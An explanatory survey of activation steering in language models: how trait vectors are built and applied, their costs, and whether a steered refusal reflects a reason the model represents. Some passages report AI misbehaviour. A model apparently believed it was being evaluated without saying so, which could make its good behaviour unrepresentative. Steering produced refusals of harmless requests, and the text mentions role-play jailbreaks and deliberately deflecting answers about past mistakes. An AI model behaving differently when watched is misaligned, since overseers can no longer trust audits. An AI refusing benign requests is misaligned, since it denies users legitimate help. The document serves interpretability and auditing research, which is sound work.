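# Activation steering for traits, and whether steered behaviour reflects a reason represented in the model

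## What activation steering is, and what it means for a model to have a reason

Activation steering changes what a language model does by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing its trained weights or the user's prompt. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. The model returns to its original behaviour when the steering stops. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful, more flattering and readier to refuse requests. It is less clear whether a steered model that refuses a request has acquired something like a reason for refusing, or only the refusal.

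### From tokens to text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers learned in training. (GPT-2 XL, a small model that featured in early steering experiments, uses 1,600 numbers per token.) The list then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part, a small network called an MLP, works on each token position separately. Each part adds its output to the list instead of replacing it. If x is the list at one token position, a layer does this:

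x̃ = x + Attention(x and the positions before it)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, a final step turns the activation at the last position into the next-token probabilities. Anything an early layer computes about a request can affect the output only through the residual stream, so the stream is a natural place to observe and change the model's computation.

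To look for a property in a model's activations, researchers usually start by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from them. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, ran the model LLaMA 7B on questions paired with true and false answers, taken from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built to catch common misconceptions. The team trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Each probe used learned weights to compute a weighted sum of the head's activations, then converted it to a value between 0 and 1. The best probe told true answers from false on 83.3% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The model's own written answers were much less accurate, and the team measured the gap between them and the probes at 40%.

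Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to convert an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to reconstruct the activation from the few nonzero entries. Each entry represents a feature with its own direction in activation space, and researchers try to interpret the feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Smith (2024) notes in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that variations on this tool have become the main method for extracting features.

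Both tools are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a high-level concept as a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the distance along that direction is the concept's intensity, and several concepts present together are the sum of their vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that people often conflate two claims, that the model stores features linearly and that a linear operation can read them back out. Ostermann and colleagues defend steering on the weaker assumption that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work. That is about as much as anyone should assume, because Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

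### Adding a vector

If a direction stands for a concept, pushing an activation along it ought to give the model more of the concept. The operation is a single addition:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and c is the steering strength. The later layers take h′ as input and are not linear, so the change in the output need not be proportional to c. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes this point at length.

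The idea predates large language models. By 2016, researchers working on image generators had found directions that put smiles on faces. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used optimisation to search for vectors that would make a frozen language model produce a chosen sentence. The current form dates from 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs no search, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

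Li and colleagues independently developed inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads towards truth. It raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Later that year, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented reading and steering as parts of one approach and applied them to honesty, power-seeking and emotion, among other things. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) then averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of using a single pair, to reduce noise, and steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

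Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what their intervention did to the model's internal representations. The truthfulness score measures the model's outputs, and quite different internal changes could have doubled it.

### Three routes to one refusal

Refusal is a simple example of a steered output. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that adding one vector made chat models refuse harmless requests, including a request for three health benefits of yoga. What might the vector have done?

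The vector might have changed the model's judgement of the request, where "judgement" means only an internal state that carries a verdict and that later layers act on. Chat models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, so somewhere between prompt and reply the network may well register whether a request is harmful. If the vector shifts that verdict, the later layers work normally on a false input and refuse a request about yoga as they would refuse one for a bomb recipe.

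The vector might instead act on a later step, where a judgement of harm leads to a refusal. The model would then refuse a request that it still represents as harmless. This is plausible because Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction that changes a model's judgement of harm and another that tends to trigger refusal without changing that judgement. The wording of the refusal is poor evidence either way. The steered model in the yoga example said that yoga could be dangerous, but refusals commonly include an explanation, so a model that has begun to refuse can be expected to give one.

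The least interesting explanation is that steering damages the model's processing. Panickssery and colleagues found that large steering strengths degraded the quality of the text, so they kept to a smaller range. If the disruption is severe enough, the model may fail to process the request properly and give a stock refusal instead. In that case the vector's direction hardly matters, and a random vector of the same length should produce refusals about as often.

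These explanations can also be true together. A vector may slightly shift the model's verdict, make an apology more likely and impair the model somewhat, and the balance of these effects may change with the steering strength.

### What counts as a reason

In everyday use, having a reason suggests deliberation, belief and perhaps consciousness. The question about steering can do without them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes as the standard case of representation something much humbler, such as the map of its surroundings that an animal's brain maintains without the animal being aware of it. In the same spirit, a model has a represented rationale for a behaviour when it holds information that favours the behaviour and produces the behaviour through that information. Three tests make this checkable:

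1. A researcher can read the information from the model's activations.
2. Changing the information changes the behaviour.
3. Changing it also changes the model's answers to other questions that depend on it.

Being able to read the information is necessary for any evidence at all, but this requirement is easy to meet. Yetman states it in terms of mutual information. For an internal state R and a feature z of the input, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H(R) measures the uncertainty about R and H(R | z) measures the uncertainty that remains once z is known. Any value above zero means that R carries information about z. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) observes that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their anxiety. It adds that the format of the information also matters. The signals leaving the retina already carry the identity of the object in view, but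 in a form that takes a great deal of further processing to extract. This is one argument for keeping probes simple, since a powerful enough classifier can extract information that the rest of the network cannot use.

Even information in a convenient format may have no effect on behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe a person judging which way a field of dots is drifting. The person's nervous system holds relevant direction signals for many individual dots and clusters, but perhaps only some contribute to the decision. Finding out which ones do requires intervening. Neuroscientists have done this with a brain area that responds to faces. Stimulating it electrically produces face-like percepts, and damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. Zou and colleagues describe the same logic for language models. Stimulating or suppressing an activity shows that it has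 an effect, removing it shows whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after complete removal shows whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour without passing the second test. Successful steering shows that the vector affects the behaviour, but the test requires evidence that the information does. To get that evidence, a researcher would steer the model towards refusal while holding its verdict on harm at the unsteered value. If the refusals disappear, the vector was causing them by changing the verdict, but if they persist, something else produced them.

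A representation is supposed to explain a range of behaviour, which is why steering should also change the answers to other questions. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also between any other two points in the city. If the person could make only one trip, we would suspect a memorised list of turns. Likewise, a model that represents yoga as harmful should call it harmful when asked directly, rank it as riskier than knitting and warn a beginner against it. A vector that simply pushes the model towards "no" will also change many answers, so a good set of questions includes some where the changed verdict implies "yes", others where it implies "no", and a few, such as the capital of France, where the answer should stay the same.

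Harding's 2023 criteria, which Yetman discusses, don't require this breadth. They tie representation to a particular task, which suits experiments because each one involves a specific task. Yetman objects that a representation tied to one task no longer explains behaviour across the range of tasks where the information matters. Yetman's view looks right for the question about reasons, because information confined to one task is hard to tell apart from a trigger. Breadth comes in degrees, though. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein similarly require a belief representation to be uniform across domains, but they expect real models to fall somewhere between full uniformity and none.

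A represented rationale can be false. Harding counts a state as a representation only if it can misrepresent, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies this requirement to neural networks. A network misrepresents two faces if it wrongly registers them as having the same expression and therefore gives the wrong label. Yetman leaves the requirement out because a mostly wrong map can still serve a driver who keeps to the highways it shows correctly. Either way, a model that refuses to discuss yoga because a vector has made it represent yoga as dangerous has a reason, though a bad one. Baker and colleagues give the parallel example of a hand closing on thin air, which is most naturally explained by an internal state that functions as if an object were there.

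Failing a test proves less than passing one, because Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient without saying whether they are necessary, and because a probe may miss a representation if it was designed for a different format. Yetman's account also covers only representations of how things are, not goals, and a model might agree with a user because it represents agreement as something to bring about. The three tests can be run on a goal too, but there is less philosophical support for using them that way.

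### Why an auditor should care

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has harmful or hidden tendencies. An auditor sees the model's behaviour in a limited number of situations and has to predict it in others, and the prediction depends on what produces the behaviour. Suppose a steered model refuses to help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. If the refusal results from a judgement that the synthesis is harmful, the auditor has some grounds to expect the model to hold back when the same synthesis is one step in a long automated task, where there is no direct request to refuse. If the steering vector only triggers the words of a refusal, the auditor has no grounds to expect this. If the vector causes refusals by damaging the model, the auditor should worry about what else it has damaged.

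A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They used natural language autoencoders, pairs of models in which one turns an activation into a text description and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. If a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, that is little evidence of how it will behave when it thinks the situation is real, and a transcript of its replies may not show which it believed.

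Some traits may need no rationale at all. Baker and colleagues mention walking robots whose legs suit many kinds of ground, so that nothing in the controller has to represent the terrain. Terseness could work like that. A vector that makes full stops and endings more likely would shorten every answer, and the model would need no information about why a short answer is better. Finding no rationale there would be no cause for alarm. (A model can also be terse for a reason, for instance because it represents the user as being in a hurry, and then it should become wordier once the user has time.)

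Honesty is different because, as Zou and colleagues define it, an honest model asserts what it thinks is true, whether or not it is true. To be honest in this sense, a model needs some internal state for its assertions to match. A vector that only made answers sound frank and plain would not ensure that they matched this state.

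## How a trait vector is built and applied

Turner and colleagues made their "Love" minus "Hate" vector from a single pair of prompts. Most trait vectors now come from dozens or thousands of responses, but the method still has only a few steps. Researchers get a model to show a trait and its opposite, record the activations, find a direction that separates the two sets, and add a multiple of that direction at one layer while the model runs. The choices made at each step affect what the vector represents and how much damage it does.

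### Contrast pairs and activations

The two sides of a contrast pair should differ in the trait and as little else as possible, but this is hard to achieve. In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) built an honesty vector for Llama-2-13b-chat from factual claims that the model had to label true or false. One side of each pair had an instruction to be honest and a correct label, and the other had an instruction to be dishonest and a wrong label. Because the instruction and the label's accuracy changed together, the resulting vector could represent honesty, accuracy or both.

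Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used tighter pairs. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, gives the model a job and describes a failure it committed earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the system prompt are identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model being steered, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote both answers itself, so the activations come from the kind of text that it actually produces. All 50 scenarios are about owning up to a mistake, however, and the vector may partly represent confession. (A later section looks at whether it works on other kinds of lying.)

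The next step is to run each response through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. A response of 200 tokens yields 200 activations, which the team averages into one:

h̄ = (1/|R|) · Σ h_j, for every token position j in the response R

Averaging makes sense for a trait such as honesty, which belongs to the whole answer, because a single activation also carries a lot of information about its particular word. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) instead takes only the activation at the last token of a prompt. The model hasn't written anything at that point, so the activation can reflect the prompt but not the answer.

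### From two sets of activations to one vector

The simplest vector is the difference of means:

v = mean(h̄ over honest responses) − mean(h̄ over dishonest responses)

Logistic regression gives an alternative. It trains a probe like those of Li and colleagues, with a weight vector w and a number b, to predict whether a response is honest:

P(honest | h̄) = σ(w·h̄ + b)

Here σ converts its input to a value between 0 and 1. The steering direction is the weight vector scaled to length 1, v̂ = w/‖w‖.

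The difference of means joins the centres of two clouds of points, while logistic regression takes the direction perpendicular to the flat boundary that best divides them. These directions can differ if the clouds are long and tilted, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the line between the means may not be the direction that separates the clouds best. Herbster and colleagues compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average over layers was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlap more. The choice of method therefore often matters little, but it can matter for traits that are hard to separate. The main practical benefit of logistic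 regression is that it also gives b, which fixes the boundary between honest and dishonest activations that two of the application rules below need.

The vector also needs a length. Herbster and colleagues project every averaged activation onto v̂, which gives a single number for how far it lies along the honesty direction. They write μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the mean projections of the honest and dishonest responses, and set

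v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) · v̂

A steering strength of 1 then moves an activation by the typical gap between a dishonest response and an honest one. Other teams use different units. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering* scales its vectors to length 1, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, scale theirs to the average activation size at the layer. A strength of 2 can therefore be a much larger change in one paper than in another.

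### Automating the recipe

Writing good contrast pairs by hand is slow. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a pipeline that starts from little more than the name of a trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a replication on a version of Llama-3.1-8B, with a list of 240 traits and a pool of 240 questions that come from Lu and colleagues. For a trait such as "playful" it runs as follows:

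1. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes a one-sentence description of the trait, five pairs of opposed system prompts and a rubric for scoring responses.
2. The subject model answers all 240 questions under each of the ten system prompts, which makes 2,400 responses.
3. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait. The pipeline drops refusals, then keeps responses to the "playful" prompts that score at least 50 and responses to the opposite prompts that score at most 50.
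4. The subject model reads each surviving response again, together with its prompts, while software records the activations at every layer and averages them over the response tokens.
5. At each layer, the pipeline subtracts the mean of the negative set from the mean of the positive set.

The output is one vector for each of the model's 32 layers. Some papers use smaller versions of this procedure. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used 400 responses per trait from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, used 20 questions per trait and required the judge to find each response coherent. It doesn't seem to matter much which model writes the system prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) tried several on the same target model and found that larger ones brought only small improvements.

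Automation doesn't guarantee a clean contrast. The cut-off of 50 admits responses that show the trait only somewhat, and if fewer than five responses pass on either side, the replication uses the unfiltered set. This happened only for "evil", presumably because the model often didn't follow the instruction to act evil, so that vector may be based partly on responses with very little evil in them. Step 4 creates a subtler problem because the system prompt is still in the context when the software records the activations, and attention carries information from it into the response tokens. The resulting vector may then represent the instruction to be playful, for example, as well as playfulness itself.

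### Three ways of applying the vector

Once the vector exists, the usual method is to add it to every token. Herbster and colleagues compare this with two rules of their own that leave some tokens alone. All three use the projection of the token's activation onto the honesty direction, ρ = h·v̂. The selective rules also use the boundary from the logistic regression, which lies at m = −b/‖w‖ along that direction. With c for the steering strength, the rules are:

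Fixed addition: h′ = h + c·v

Shift to a target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)·v̂ if ρ < m, otherwise h′ = h, where s = μ⁺ + c·σ⁺

Reflection: h′ = h + 2c(m − ρ)·v̂ if ρ < m, otherwise h′ = h

Here σ⁺ is the standard deviation of the honest projections. The target rule moves every token on the dishonest side to the same point, s. Reflection moves a token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, and at c = 1 the token ends up the same distance from the boundary on the other side. None of the rules changes the component of the activation perpendicular to v̂.

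An example with invented numbers shows how differently they behave. Suppose honest responses have a mean projection of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, dishonest responses have a mean projection of −2, and the boundary is at 0. The gap between the means is then 4. Take an honest token at 1.5, a dishonest token at −2, and a token from an unrelated text, such as a recipe, at −0.2.

At a strength of 1, fixed addition moves all three tokens up by 4, including the honest one. The target rule moves the dishonest token to the target of 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 and leaves the honest one at 1.5. Reflection adds 2 × 1 × (0 − (−2)) = 4 to the dishonest token, which takes it to 2, and also leaves the honest one unchanged. The lower rows of the table use 4, 36 and 4, the strengths the team chose for honesty in Llama.

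| Rule and strength | Honest token | Dishonest token | Recipe token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.5 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Fixed addition, c = 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Target, c = 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reflection, c = 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fixed addition, c = 4 | 17.5 | 14 | 15.8 |
| Target, c = 36 | 1.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Reflection, c = 4 | 1.5 | 14 | 1.4 |

At a strength of 1, all the rules put the dishonest token close to where honest responses normally lie, but none does at the strengths the team used. A "reflection" with c = 4 sends a token seven times as far past the boundary as it was short of it, and the target is 36 standard deviations above the honest mean. That figure exaggerates the departure, because the team measured the spread on averaged responses, which vary less than single tokens. Still, it is hard to call the result a normal honest activation, and a model steered this way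 can behave honestly without being in the state it is in when it is honest without steering.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

No formula gives the right layer or strength, so researchers try many. For Llama, Herbster and colleagues tried 80 layers, with five strengths for fixed addition and seven for each of the other rules, which makes 1,520 settings in a full grid. They gave the model the dishonest system prompt on 112 test scenarios and steered it towards honesty. A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, scored each response from 0 to 100 for honesty and separately for coherence. They then picked the setting with the highest honesty score among those whose coherence score was at least 90% of the unsteered model's under an honest prompt.

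The effect peaked near layer 26, about a third of the way through the network. Without steering, the model scored 93 for honesty under the honest prompt and 24 under the dishonest one. Under the dishonest prompt, fixed addition raised the score to 75, the target rule to 77 and reflection to 62. The team appears to have chosen the settings on the same scenarios it reports, which would inflate these scores a little. However, the similarity between steered responses and ordinary honest ones, which is measured without the judge, was also highest around layers 23 to 26, which supports the location of the peak.

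A layer that works well in one model may not work well in another. On Qwen3.6-27B the best layer was the middle one, 32 of 64. Many researchers use the middle layer by default, as Wu and Henriksson did, but in Llama that would have been layer 40, well past the best layer. Herbster and colleagues argue that a sweep need not take much compute, because the extreme early and late layers respond poorly and can be skipped, the same range of strengths worked for each trait they tried, and the differences between layers are large enough to show up on a small test set.

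Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to choose the layer without steering. Billa takes the matrix a model uses to score possible next tokens in its final step, applies it to the activations at earlier layers, and measures how accessible a concept is at each one. Across 24 pairs of opposed concepts in five models, the measure's peak correlated with how well steering worked at 0.86 to 0.91, and the correlation for predicting the best layer was 0.63 to 0.92. In a demonstration on two small models, steering redirected the text at the recommended layer but had no effect at the middle layer. The method should suit concepts with an obvious vocabulary, so honesty, which has no particular words, may be a harder case.

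The choice of token positions mattered as much as the choice of rule. The scores above come from steering every token, including those in the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens Llama generated, scores fell from 75 to 38 for fixed addition, from 77 to 42 for the target rule, and from 62 to 42 for reflection. They attribute this to prompt steering weakening the dishonest instruction before the model starts to answer. If so, much of the gain comes from changing how the model processes its instructions, and less from making it more honest as it writes.

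### What steering costs

A steered model is useful only if it can still do other tasks. Herbster and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares two models' answers to ordinary requests. They compared the steered model with the unsteered one, so a win rate of 0.50 means steering did no harm. With the honesty vector on Llama, the win rate was about 0.09 for both fixed addition and the target rule, and about 0.42 for reflection. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the unsteered model scored 82.2%. Reflection lowered this to 78.9%, fixed addition to roughly 69% and the target rule to 65.8%.

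The coherence scores barely reflected this. On the honesty scenarios, they fell only from 95 to between 87 and 89 and hardly differed between the rules. A model can write fluent, well-organised text and still give much worse answers, so a steering experiment that checks only fluency will miss most of the damage.

Fixed addition moves every token, including those that don't need moving, so its side effects are unsurprising. The target rule was meant to avoid them by leaving honest tokens alone. But the classifier learned its boundary only from confessions and evasions, so its training didn't establish which side a recipe or an algebra problem should fall on. In Llama, tokens from ordinary requests project near or below the honesty boundary, so the target rule treats many of them as dishonest and moves them all the way to the target. In the example above, the recipe token was only 0.2 short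 of the boundary, but the target rule moved it by 20.2. Reflection moved it by 1.6, because its correction shrinks as a token gets closer to the boundary.

The results from other settings fit this explanation. The target rule lowered MMLU by only about 0.6 points under honesty steering on Qwen and by about 4 points under compassion steering on Llama, so the rule isn't harmful everywhere. A direct test would be to lower Llama's honesty boundary until it sits below most neutral text and rerun the benchmarks. Reflection's advantage may also come partly from its weaker effect, since it closed 55% of the gap between the dishonest and honest prompts, compared with 77% for the target rule.

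Lu and colleagues independently arrived at a rule that avoids the sudden jump. Their vector, the Assistant Axis, runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default persona as a helpful assistant. They call the rule activation capping:

h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

With v scaled to length 1, a token whose projection is below the threshold τ moves up to exactly τ, and other tokens don't move. A token slightly below τ therefore moves only slightly. They set τ from the spread of projections in a large collection of responses to varied questions, including responses in the default persona, and applied the rule at 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B. The rule cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to misbehave by giving it a character to play, without lowering performance on four benchmarks.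 The trait and the tests differ from those in the honesty experiments, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a selective rule works better when small errors in the threshold cause only small movements.

Steering towards even a mild-sounding trait can make a model's answers worse. Wu and Henriksson added persona vectors at a strength of 2 while models answered school questions in science and English. On the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, steering away from each of the seven traits lowered the quality of the answers, and steering towards "serious" and "factual" caused some of the largest drops. The failures included invented evidence and fragments of planning text in the answers. If steering a model towards "factual" makes it invent evidence, the vector is disrupting the model more than adding the trait. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, none of the changes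 in quality was statistically significant.

### Does the vector detect a behaviour or predict it?

A better rule can't help much if the vector points in the wrong direction. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, suspect that this is a common problem. The usual method takes activations from responses that already contain the behaviour, so the direction it finds may track whether a text contains the behaviour rather than whether the model is about to produce it. The researchers call the first kind of direction a detection feature and the second a prediction feature.

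The team looked for the difference in four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. They cut each response after every sentence, had the model finish it at least ten times from each cut, and recorded how often the behaviour appeared. A small change in wording can shift these odds. For one harmful request, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied 70% of the time after the opening "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to".

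The team then trained two probes of the same design to predict these odds. The first was trained on the activations at the end of every sentence, and it identified the likelier outcome 64% to 91% of the time across the models and behaviours. The second was trained only on the final answers, which is roughly where a steering vector usually comes from. It did significantly worse than the first on the early reasoning, but the gap closed towards the end, and the two performed equally well on the final answers.

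This is good evidence that a probe trained on finished behaviour can't reliably forecast behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model has two separate representations, because the second probe wasn't trained on chains of thought, and some of its errors may come from the unfamiliar kind of text.

Kortukov and colleagues also did not test whether adding a prediction direction to the activations steers better. In their method, the model instead writes ten candidates for each next sentence, and a probe picks the one that makes the target behaviour most or least likely. On the DeepSeek model, this changed behaviour about as much as a difference-of-means vector did at settings that kept most of the vector's output usable. It raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, in one case out of 12, while the vector raised it in nine. With gpt-oss-20b, the vector had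 a stronger effect on three of the six behaviours but made nearly all the output unusable on the other three. Choosing between sentences that the model wrote unaided is bound to do less damage than altering its activations, so these results don't show that the damage came from using a detection vector.

Detection vectors can evidently still steer, since the honesty vector came from finished responses and raised honesty a great deal. One possible reason is that models tend to continue a text in the way it began. If the vector makes the model represent the conversation so far as candid, the model may continue candidly without representing honesty as a goal. A vector taken from the last token of the prompt would help test this, because there is no finished answer to detect at that point. The vector could still reflect an instruction to be honest, so the contrast pairs would need honest and dishonest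 answers produced under the same instructions.

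## How the rest of the network turns an added vector into different output

A steering vector affects a model's output through the layers that come after it. Herbster and colleagues added their honesty vector near layer 26 of Llama's 80 layers, so more than fifty layers processed it before the model produced a word. Whether a steered model has a reason for its behaviour depends on what those layers do with the vector.

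### Where attention looks and what it copies

Each attention head brings in information from other token positions in two steps. First it gives a weight to every position it can see, by comparing a query computed from the current activation with a key computed from each of the others. The weights add up to 1. Then it copies a transformed version of each activation in proportion to its weight:

head output at position i = Σ_j A_ij · h_j W

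Here A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. The query-key (QK) circuit computes A_ij, and the output-value (OV) circuit applies W. An added vector could affect either step.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, separated steering's effect on which tokens attention heads copy from and its effect on what they copy. They studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, adding a difference-of-means vector to make the models refuse harmless requests and subtracting it to make them comply with harmful ones. To block the first effect, they ran the model without steering before each new token, saved its attention weights, and used those weights at every layer of the steered run. This removed only 8.83% of steering's effect on average, and Gemma still refused 97 of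 100 harmless requests. Freezing what the heads copy removed 64% of the effect.

Some simple algebra helps explain the difference. Steering puts the same vector at every position and the weights add up to 1, so each head passes on one whole copy of the vector wherever it looks:

Σ_j A_ij · (h_j + c·v)W = Σ_j A_ij · h_j W + c·vW

Real models rescale each activation first, which makes the last term larger for some prompts than for others but doesn't change its direction. The algebra doesn't show how much the vector also changes the weights, so the freezing experiment was still necessary. Cheng and colleagues call vW the steering value vector. Removing it from every head cost 47% of the effect, and keeping the original vector out of the MLPs cost 45%. (These losses overlap, so they needn't add up to 100%.)

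The team multiplied each head's vW by the matrix that scores next tokens to see what the heads turn the vector into. They did this for the difference-of-means vector and for two refusal vectors they had trained directly on example responses. One head in Gemma's layer 16 promoted words close to "forbidden" for all three, although one of the vectors gave only meaningless fragments before the heads processed it. A head in layer 17 counteracted the others by suppressing harm-related words. The promoted words concern both harm and refusal, so they don't establish whether steering changes the model's judgement of harm.

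The three vectors point in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet they act through much the same parts of the network. The team steered each model while holding most connections between its components at their unsteered values. Letting about 10% of the connections change was enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% and could replace one another. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

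Most of the vector's own entries can be removed too. Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of them to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and keep most of the effect. With only nine of its 3,072 entries left, Llama's difference-of-means vector lost about 5% of its success on one set of harmful requests. Deleting a random 40% of the entries also weakened the effect only slightly, so the refusal signal seems to be spread redundantly over many entries, a few of which are particularly effective.

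These findings come from one trait, one layer per model and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the team didn't look inside the MLPs. Other vectors may act through different parts of the network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined a vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning and added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector kept more than half its benefit when it skipped attention, because it could still act through the last MLP and directly on the scores for the next token. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how injected concepts lead a model to report that it has detected them. The influence began in the layer right after the injection, was consistently strong in an MLP seven layers later, and also ran through attention near the end of the network.

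### Steering as a change of prior

A circuit shows which components transmit the vector's effect, but it doesn't say how that effect combines with the content of a prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that it works like a prior in Bayesian reasoning. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. In logarithms, the odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. On this account, steering changes the first term and the prompt supplies the second:

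log odds of the concept = b + a·c + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, c is the steering strength, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt. The number γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was given up to 128 example answers in the character of, for instance, a psychopath, and was then asked whether it would say various statements. The character's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made "yes" more likely could not have produced the results.

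Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds are then −6 + 2c + √N, which gives these probabilities of answering in character:

| Steering strength | No examples | 16 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| c = 2 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |

Steering adds 4 to the log odds in every column. With no examples this leaves the behaviour rare, with 16 it turns an unlikely answer into the usual one, and with 64 there is little left to change. The point where both answers are equally likely comes at

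N* = (−(b + a·c)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 36 examples without steering and 4 with it. A small change in strength can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour if the prompt has already brought the model close to this point.

The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's average behaviour, and the figure was about the same for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The equation does not hold at large strengths, where the answers drifted towards 50–50 even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

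Bigelow and colleagues describe the change as a change in the model's belief, but they assume that the probability of an in-character answer equals the belief in the character. A vector could shift the log odds by the same amount without changing the representation of the character, by acting on a later step where the character determines the answer. The yoga refusal had the same ambiguity. Bigelow and colleagues also assume in their derivation that the directions for different concepts barely overlap, which isn't always true. *Stories in Space* (2026), which follows a model's beliefs about several concepts over the course of a story, reports that steering for sadness also affected belief in anger.

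Still, the account explains how a vector that carries no information about a request can affect the model's responses to different requests differently. Someone who distrusts strangers needs less evidence to refuse a stranger a favour, but the evidence still affects the decision. Likewise, a steered model might refuse a borderline request because of something in the request that would have been too weak to cause a refusal without steering.

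### One constant vector, conditional behaviour

Every layer can include a bias term, a constant added to its output whatever the input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing this constant. Fine-tuning could therefore produce a steering vector unintentionally. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that it often does.

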